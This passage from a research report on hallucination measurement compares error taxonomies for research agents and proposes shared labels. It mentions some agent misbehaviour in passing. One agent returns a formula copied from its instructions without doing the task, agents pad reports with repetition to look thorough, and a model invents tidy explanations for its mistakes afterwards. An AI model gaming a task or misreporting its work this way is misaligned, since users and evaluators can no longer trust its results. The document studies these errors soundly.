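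So the annotators didn't reliably pick out the same weaker answers. Perhaps the weaknesses were too small to matter, or perhaps the annotators couldn't recognize them. There are too few low ratings to tell which. But the annotators' average ratings correlated moderately with the judge's (0.59), so they probably contained some useful information.

For the same annotators and answers, alpha was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved documents, where the ratings varied more. A better test of faithfulness would include some answers with planted errors for the annotators to find.

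Researchers who publish hallucination rates should report the distribution of ratings along with alpha, because either summary of agreement can mislead on its own. Readers told only that annotators agreed on nearly all answers won't know that the annotators may be unable to identify an unfaithful one, while an alpha of 0.01 alone makes the labels sound like random noise.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

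Hallucination rates are safest to compare when the models took the same version of the same test, with the same judge and the same access to tools. Vectara's rates can be compared with each other if the models' answer rates are also similar. The company's chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles, which keeps their answer rates close.

Comparisons over time are riskier because the tests and their graders change. AA-Omniscience v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original, even though they haven't got worse. Vectara's rates also rose sharply when it replaced its original 1,000 articles with longer and harder ones. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched several of its checks to a newer grading model. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point,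 but one unchanged model gained 2.7 points.

Judges can differ even within one company. Researchers at Vectara developed a second judge, FaithJudge, a language model that receives examples of hallucinations labelled by people. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), it agrees with human judgements notably better than earlier automatic methods. Its separate leaderboard covers answers to questions as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.85% for GPT-4o. These rates can be compared with each other, but not with rates from the HHEM leaderboard.

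Rates with different units or evidence sets shouldn't appear in the same ranking. For example, the rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools are shares of answers that were incorrect or misgrounded. They don't show that these tools are less reliable than a chatbot whose claims are false 5% of the time.

Percentage reductions don't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues ask what it actually measures to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Suppose the model from the 100-question example starts declining half of the questions it used to answer, whether or not it knows the answer:

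| | Before | After | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 10 / 30 | 30 / 5 / 65 | |
| Wrong / all questions | 10% | 5% | 50% lower |
| Wrong / answers given | 14% | 14% | None |
| Wrong / questions not answered correctly | 25% | 7% | 71% lower |

A company could truthfully announce any of these three results. The model has become half as useful, and its answers are no more reliable.

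A published rate should therefore come with enough information for readers to work out what it means:

- the task, and whether the model could search the web;
- the evidence set, and whether the checker received all of it;
- the unit, and whether the average is over claims or answers;
- the number of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers, and of runs that produced no answer;
- how the checker treated hedged claims, since Liu and colleagues argue that "X is likely true" shouldn't count as "X is true";
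- the judge and its version, with the shares of real errors it catches and sound claims it wrongly flags;
- the model version and settings, the date, and how much the result varies between runs.

The counts are the most useful item on this list and the easiest to provide. They fit in one sentence, such as "Munin with Qwen3.8 answered 174 of 199 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declined 15", and readers can use them to calculate whichever rate they need.

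## Where the taxonomies agree, where they clash, and what words they could share

Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers makes hallucination rates easier to compare. It doesn't make counts of particular errors easier to compare, because each team has its own list of errors and its own names for them.

### Six lists side by side

The table compares six lists. OPPO drew DEFT from finished reports, and Wan and colleagues drew the DeepVerifier taxonomy from failed runs. Yu and colleagues' list also comes from logs. Zhan and colleagues use the PING scheme to check every claim and action. REFLECT is the set of planted errors in *Time to REFLECT*, and DeepTRACE's measures come from users' complaints. A dash means the list has no category for the error.

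| Error | DEFT | DeepVerifier | Yu and colleagues | PING | REFLECT | DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | Failure to Understand Requirements | Problem understanding | – | Intent: restriction neglect | Constraint drop | – |
| Poor search | Insufficient External Information Acquisition | Finding sources | Ineffective query; surface-level skimming | Intent: deviated actions | Execution stagnation; shallow reflection; argument corruption | – |
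| Stopping too early | – | Reasoning | Premature stopping | – | – | – |
| Omission | Information Handling Deficiency | – | Observation neglect | Noise-induced | Evidence omission (run); incomplete coverage (report) | One-sided answer |
| Misattribution | – | – | – | Grounding: misattribution | Wrong source citation (run); citation groundedness (report) | Citation accuracy |
| Fabrication | Strategic Content Fabrication | Reasoning | Synthesis hallucination | Grounding: fabrication | Evidence fabrication; tool response hallucination (run); fabrication (report) | Unsupported statements |
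| Unresolved conflict between sources | Information Integration Failure | – | Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias | – | – | – |
| Propagation | – | – | – | Propagation | – | – |
| Drift | – | Problem understanding | Goal drifting; rabbit hole trap | Intent: deviated actions | Topical misalignment | – |
| Poor writing | Redundant Content Piling; Structural Organization Dysfunction; Content Specification Deviation | – | – | – | Expression quality; incoherence | Relevant statements |
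| Tool failure | – | Action errors | Ten system-level errors | – | Wrong tool selection | – |

The DeepVerifier column gives the taxonomy's five broad classes, so a dash there means only that no class is specifically about the error.

Fabrication is the only error that all six lists include. Five lists cover poor search and five cover omission, but only PING has a category for propagation. Of the 66 cells, 28 are blank.

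Many of the matches are loose. For example, a one-sided answer is an omission only if the agent found the other side's arguments. Some categories don't fit any row, such as DEFT's Lack of Analytical Depth and DeepTRACE's measure of overconfidence.

### Why some cells are blank

DeepTRACE's blanks are mostly there because its checkers get only an answer and a list of sources, which don't show whether the agent stopped searching too early or tried to open a page that didn't load.

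DEFT's blank for misattribution has a similar explanation, because OPPO's labelling tool doesn't include the sources. OPPO looked for missing categories by coding 36 records from the two agents it had held back. It found none and concluded that the list had reached saturation, the point in grounded theory at which new data add no new categories. But coders who don't open the sources could read any number of reports without discovering misattribution, so a saturated list may still omit errors that its coders couldn't see.

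Other blanks are deliberate. Zhan and colleagues study only the language model's errors, so PING has no category for a failed tool. They also couldn't score Grok for intent or propagation, because its website doesn't show its planning.

REFLECT plants each error without changing the rest of the run. This design rules out two of the categories it lacks, stopping too early and error propagation, because the first would remove later steps and the second would change them.

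A few blanks are harder to explain. Yu and colleagues had the logs as well as the reports, yet their list has no category for a true claim with the wrong citation. PING's checker accepts a claim as soon as one page supports it, even when it also has access to conflicting pages. A blank is therefore weak evidence that an error is rare.

### The plant answer under each list

The choice of list makes a large difference to the four claims in the plant answer:

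| List | 1. Opened in May 2019 | 2. Employs 900 people | 3. County's largest plant | 4. Will close in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFT | No clear category | Information Handling Deficiency | Strategic Content Fabrication | Strategic Content Fabrication |
| DeepVerifier | No clear category | Finding sources or reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Yu and colleagues | No category | Contradiction neglect | Synthesis hallucination | Synthesis hallucination |
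| PING | Misattribution | No error in the claim | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| REFLECT, run | Wrong source citation | Evidence omission | Tool response hallucination | Tool response hallucination |
| REFLECT, report | Citation groundedness | Fabrication | Evidence omission | Fabrication |
| DeepTRACE | Inaccurate citation | No error | Unsupported statement | Unsupported statement |

Claim 2, the outdated workforce figure, gets the widest range of labels. It passes under PING and DeepTRACE because page A supports it. DEFT classifies it as a retrieval failure, although the agent had retrieved the right number on page B.

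In REFLECT, the label for claim 2 depends on whether the judge looks at the run or the report. In the run, the agent left out evidence it had collected. In the report, the figure is a "fabrication", because the definition includes any demonstrably false fact. Most people would take "fabrication" to mean that the agent made up the number, which it didn't.

Only REFLECT's report categories separate claim 3, which is true, from claim 4, which is false.

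An error can fit more than one label even within a single taxonomy. REFLECT's report-level definition of fabrication also includes facts "attributed to the wrong entity/source", so Claim 1 fits both fabrication and citation groundedness.

### REFLECT's use of "faithfulness" and "omission"

Ji and colleagues call a text faithful if it agrees with its source. *Time to REFLECT* puts eight of its 17 error types under "faithfulness", and they account for 221 of its 472 planted errors:

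- In reasoning, the agent leaves out evidence or invents it.
- In tool use, it drops a restriction from a search or enters a wrong value, or the tool returns something outside the scope of the request.
- In reports, it cites badly, gives too little evidence or states something false.

The tool-use errors are only distantly related to the ordinary meaning of "hallucination". If an agent searches for articles from 2024 and the search engine returns articles from 2019, the agent hasn't misrepresented anything yet.

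The broad category makes the judges' scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex gave the original a higher score in 19.7% of the faithfulness cases in reasoning, 59.7% of those in tool use and 51.8% of those in reports. The three sets contain different errors, which alone may explain the gaps, so these percentages don't show whether the model detects unfaithfulness better at some stages than at others.

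Citations that don't support their claims also change category. They come under "groundedness" in a run but under "faithfulness" in a report, even though the error type is called "citation groundedness".

"Evidence omission" has two almost opposite definitions. In a run, it means that the agent collected relevant evidence but didn't use it in the answer. In a report, it means that the agent made an important claim without enough evidence. In the plant example, the unused figure of 640 fits the first definition, and the unsupported claim 3 fits the second. A total for "evidence omission" that included both would mix two different errors.

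### Is an ignored restriction a hallucination?

If a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent searches for all jobs, PING counts this as an intent hallucination. REFLECT calls the same error a constraint drop and classes it under faithfulness. In Liu and colleagues' W, V, P framework, it would be an instruction-following error if the agent understood the situation but ignored the goal.

*Time to REFLECT* includes tables that match each of its error types to earlier work. For constraint drop, the tables list four earlier names, none of which contains the word "hallucination": "constraint ignorance", "implicit parameter reasoning", "query appropriateness" and "insufficient information". For a wrong value in a search or other tool call, the earlier names include both "incorrect argument" and "tool content hallucination".

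Liu and colleagues' usage is better here. If the agent lists part-time jobs without describing their hours, the user needs a different search, and checking the claims against the sources won't reveal the problem. If the agent says the part-time jobs are full-time, it also makes a false claim. An agent can make either error without the other. "Ignored restriction" describes the first error more clearly than any technical name.

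### Symptoms, stages and causes

The lists also clash because some labels describe a symptom in the answer, others the stage where the error occurred, and others its cause. Most of the lists mix these kinds of label.

OPPO presents DEFT's three groups as roughly the beginning, middle and end of a run. It puts fabrication in the last group, generation, although an agent can invent a figure in its notes long before it writes the report. Without a log of the run, anyone classifying the error has to partly guess the stage at which it happened.

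Some of DEFT's definitions also include a cause. Redundant Content Piling applies to an agent that repeats itself to fill gaps or make its work look thorough. If two subagents wrote the same paragraph and the lead agent kept both, the reader would see the same repetition for a different reason. It isn't clear whether a labeller should use the category in that case.

DeepVerifier's class for running out of steps and PING's category for propagation are also different in kind from the rest of their lists.

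Fei and colleagues' ARFT avoids some of this confusion by labelling stage and root cause separately, which makes it easier to spot related errors in different parts of a run. For example, an agent may consider only one hypothesis while planning, keep polishing a minor result during the experiment, and then fail to act on its own review. ARFT groups all three errors under cognitive depth, whereas a list organised by stage would separate them.

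Even so, eight of ARFT's patterns have no single stage. One of them, success for the wrong reason, appeared in 43.8% of the runs, and a label for the result alone would not record it.

### How much the agreement proves

Several of the six teams borrowed from earlier lists, so their agreement on fabrication is weaker evidence that it is a natural category than six independent discoveries would be.

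OPPO took its three seed concepts from two earlier papers, one by Tang and colleagues on sharing experience between agents and one by Cemri and colleagues on why multi-agent systems fail. The final definition of Failure to Understand Requirements matches its seed except that it begins with "The system" instead of "The agent", so DEFT's coders didn't discover this category. The language models that did the open coding may also have learned common error names in training.

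Wan and colleagues built their taxonomy from their own logs, but they cite OPPO's study as earlier work, so they may have had DEFT's categories in mind.

REFLECT borrowed much more. Its researchers assembled the list from earlier taxonomies and then checked it against natural runs, with a separate bucket for failures that fitted none of the categories. Their tables of earlier work show where the overlap is greatest:

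| Earlier work | REFLECT error types that list it |
|---|---|
| AgentErrorTaxonomy, a general list of agent errors by Zhu and colleagues | 6 of 10 in runs |
| Zhan and colleagues' benchmark | 3 of 10 in runs |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues' expert schema | 7 of 7 in reports |
| Dr. Bench, a benchmark for research reports | 7 of 7 in reports |

A listing doesn't prove that an error type came from that work, because the tables also record overlap. But the listings do mean that REFLECT and the expert schema shouldn't count as independent support for the same report errors. REFLECT and PING aren't independent either. The tables still call Zhan and colleagues' taxonomy PIES, so REFLECT was working from the version that PING replaced.

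The tables also show that the earlier terms don't match one for one. Zhan and colleagues' "hallucination" appears beside both evidence omission and evidence fabrication. So does "groundedness" from SeekBench, a benchmark for agents that look up information. Incomplete references in the expert schema correspond to both bad citations and missing evidence. Merging published counts by matching names would require dividing these categories, and the totals don't contain enough information to do that.

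A category is best supported when groups that started with different material all find it. DeepTRACE, which began with users' complaints, and the expert schema, which began with scientists' comments on answers about their own papers, both include misattribution. ARFT, which came from logs of scientific experiments, includes citations that don't support their claims, and the legal audit found misgrounded answers. Misattribution is therefore better established than you would think from its three entries in the comparison table. Unsupported claims are also well established, because users, scientists and people reading logs all found them.

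The case for propagation as a separate category is weaker. PING and ARFT both include it, but detecting propagation requires judging what would have happened without the first error.

Labeling the same runs with two of the lists would directly test whether they agree, which similar wording isn't enough to establish. If nearly everything one team called "observation neglect" were labeled "noise-induced hallucination" under the other list, the two names could share a definition.

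### Proposals for common terms

Liu and colleagues want to keep the word "hallucination" because they think replacing an established term is unrealistic. They ask each evaluator to state what counts as true, what the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

They apply this test to existing benchmarks. FavaBench does fairly well because its retrieval logs show what information the model had. HaluEval does less well because some of its multi-step questions leave unclear both which source defines the truth and what access the model has to it.

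This proposal would clear up many disagreements over truth, but an evaluator still needs to record separately whether the sources support each claim.

Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, wants a vocabulary that ordinary users can share with developers. Beyer had no previous experience with AI and spent more than 660 hours using Claude, mainly for legal research. The result is a list of 22 patterns sorted by the faulty logic behind them instead of by their symptoms. Beyer divides what people usually call hallucination into six patterns, including these three:

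- **Interpolation error:** the model fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible.
- **Retrieval contamination:** it brings in the wrong associations from its training data.
- **Verification-induced fabrication:** it confirms an answer when the user asks for a check, without checking again.

Beyer argues that the patterns need different responses. Giving the model more source material may help with the first but make the second worse. This is a good reason to describe errors more specifically than "the AI hallucinated".

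Users can't observe these causes. A wrong case citation looks the same whether the model filled a gap or mixed up two cases. Beyer often named patterns by asking Claude what kind of mistake it had made. Yet one of the 22 patterns, retrospective coherence bias, is the model's tendency to invent a tidy explanation for a mistake afterwards. If Claude has this tendency, its answers are weak evidence for the other patterns.

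Beyer's list comes from one person's work with one model, so it can't show how common the patterns are. But it includes errors that develop over a long collaboration and that studies of single runs would miss, such as a model gradually losing track of instructions from earlier sessions.

### A minimum shared vocabulary

The following five labels are a synthesis. None of the published lists uses exactly this set.

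1. **Truth:** Is the claim true, false or unknown, and as of what date?
2. **Support:** Does a named evidence set support the claim, contradict it, do both or do neither? The checker should give separate verdicts for the cited page and for everything retrieved.
3. **Omission:** What relevant evidence did the agent retrieve and leave out? This label applies to the whole answer.
4. **Stage:** Where does the error first appear in the run? Without a log, the answer is usually "unknown".
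5. **Suspected cause:** Why does the labeller think the error happened, and what is the evidence?

Support, omission and stage come fairly directly from the overlap between the lists. Truth has no row of its own in the comparison table because many of the checkers use only the agent's sources, but Claim 2 shows why truth needs a separate label. The suspected cause also needs its own label, so that a guess about the cause doesn't become part of the error's name.

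Suppose the log shows that the agent invented the 2028 closure in its notes. The labels for the plant answer would be:

| Claim | Truth in 2026 | Cited page | All retrieved pages | Stage | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Doesn't support it | Page B supports it | Citing | Mixed up the pages |
| 2 | False | Supports it | Page A supports it; page B contradicts it | Unknown | Missed the conflict or trusted the company |
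| 3 | True | No citation | Neither | Writing | Answered from memory |
| 4 | False | No citation | Neither | Notes | Unknown |

The omission is page B's figure of 640 employees and its report of layoffs.

With these labels, researchers can calculate error counts under several published definitions without checking the answer again:

| Definition | Which claims count | In the plant answer |
|---|---|---|
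| Maynez and colleagues' hallucination | Claims with no support in the source | 3 and 4 |
| Kalai and colleagues' hallucination | False claims | 2 and 4 |
| Hallucination in the legal audit | False claims, and claims with a citation that doesn't support them | 1, 2 and 4 |
| PING's grounding hallucination | Claims with no support in anything retrieved, or with the wrong citation | 1, 3 and 4 |

Each of the four definitions covers a different set of claims. Researchers could still compare their results while disagreeing about which set should be called "hallucination".

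Familiar words can remain as shorthand. "Misattribution" can mean that the cited page doesn't support the claim but another retrieved page does. "Fabrication" is riskier because it implies that the claim is false or that the agent made it up. "Unsupported by anything retrieved" is longer but accurate for claims 3 and 4.

These labels don't cover everything in the comparison table. A list of part-time jobs can be true and well supported and still ignore the user's request. A checklist of the user's requirements works better for this problem than another error category. OPPO's results show why checklist scores and error labels should stay separate. Kimi K2 and Gemini's deep-research agent met similar shares of the checklist items, 66.6% and 63.0%, but OPPO's scores imply that 87 of Kimi's 100 reports had failures in the generation group, compared with 29 of Gemini's.

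Poor writing and tool failures also need their own measures. Labellers may answer the five questions more consistently than they would choose between 14 overlapping categories, but this needs testing.

### Why one list won't suit every use

People can share a vocabulary without using the same list of errors. Beyer points out that regulators, engineers and users have different needs. A regulator may want to know which risks a company has to manage, an engineer needs to find the faulty component, and a user mainly needs to know what to do about the answer. A single category for false statements and bad citations may suit a lawyer, but the engineer who has to fix them needs a separate category for each.

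The categories a taxonomy needs also depend on its subject. Editorialising is an important category for news but would rarely apply to a list of chemical properties. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to learn to solve differential equations from training data. The instructions happened to mention the exact solution to one equation, and the agent's program returned that formula without reading the training data. Its answer was true and had support in a document, but the agent hadn't done the task. A taxonomy for automated experiments needs a category for this error, which most taxonomies for search agents can leave out.

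Liu and colleagues argue that a common framework is useful even if each field has its own engineering solutions, because it helps explain why a solution works in one field and not in another. For example, retrieval often helps with factual questions because the missing facts are in documents, but it helps much less when an agent has to track the state of a running program. They also note that a model can become more faithful in its summaries while becoming less accurate about the world.

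This is a good argument for common labels for truth and support, but it doesn't show that all fields need the same error categories. A universal list would need categories for news, law, software, experiments and long conversations. Most would go unused in any one study, and labellers could more easily give the same mistake different names.

Detailed labelling also takes a lot of work. A team that has changed only the citing step of its agent may need just the two support verdicts, and investigating the cause of every error would waste effort. The team could keep its own categories for daily work and apply all five labels to a small published sample. Other researchers could then work out how its categories correspond to theirs.
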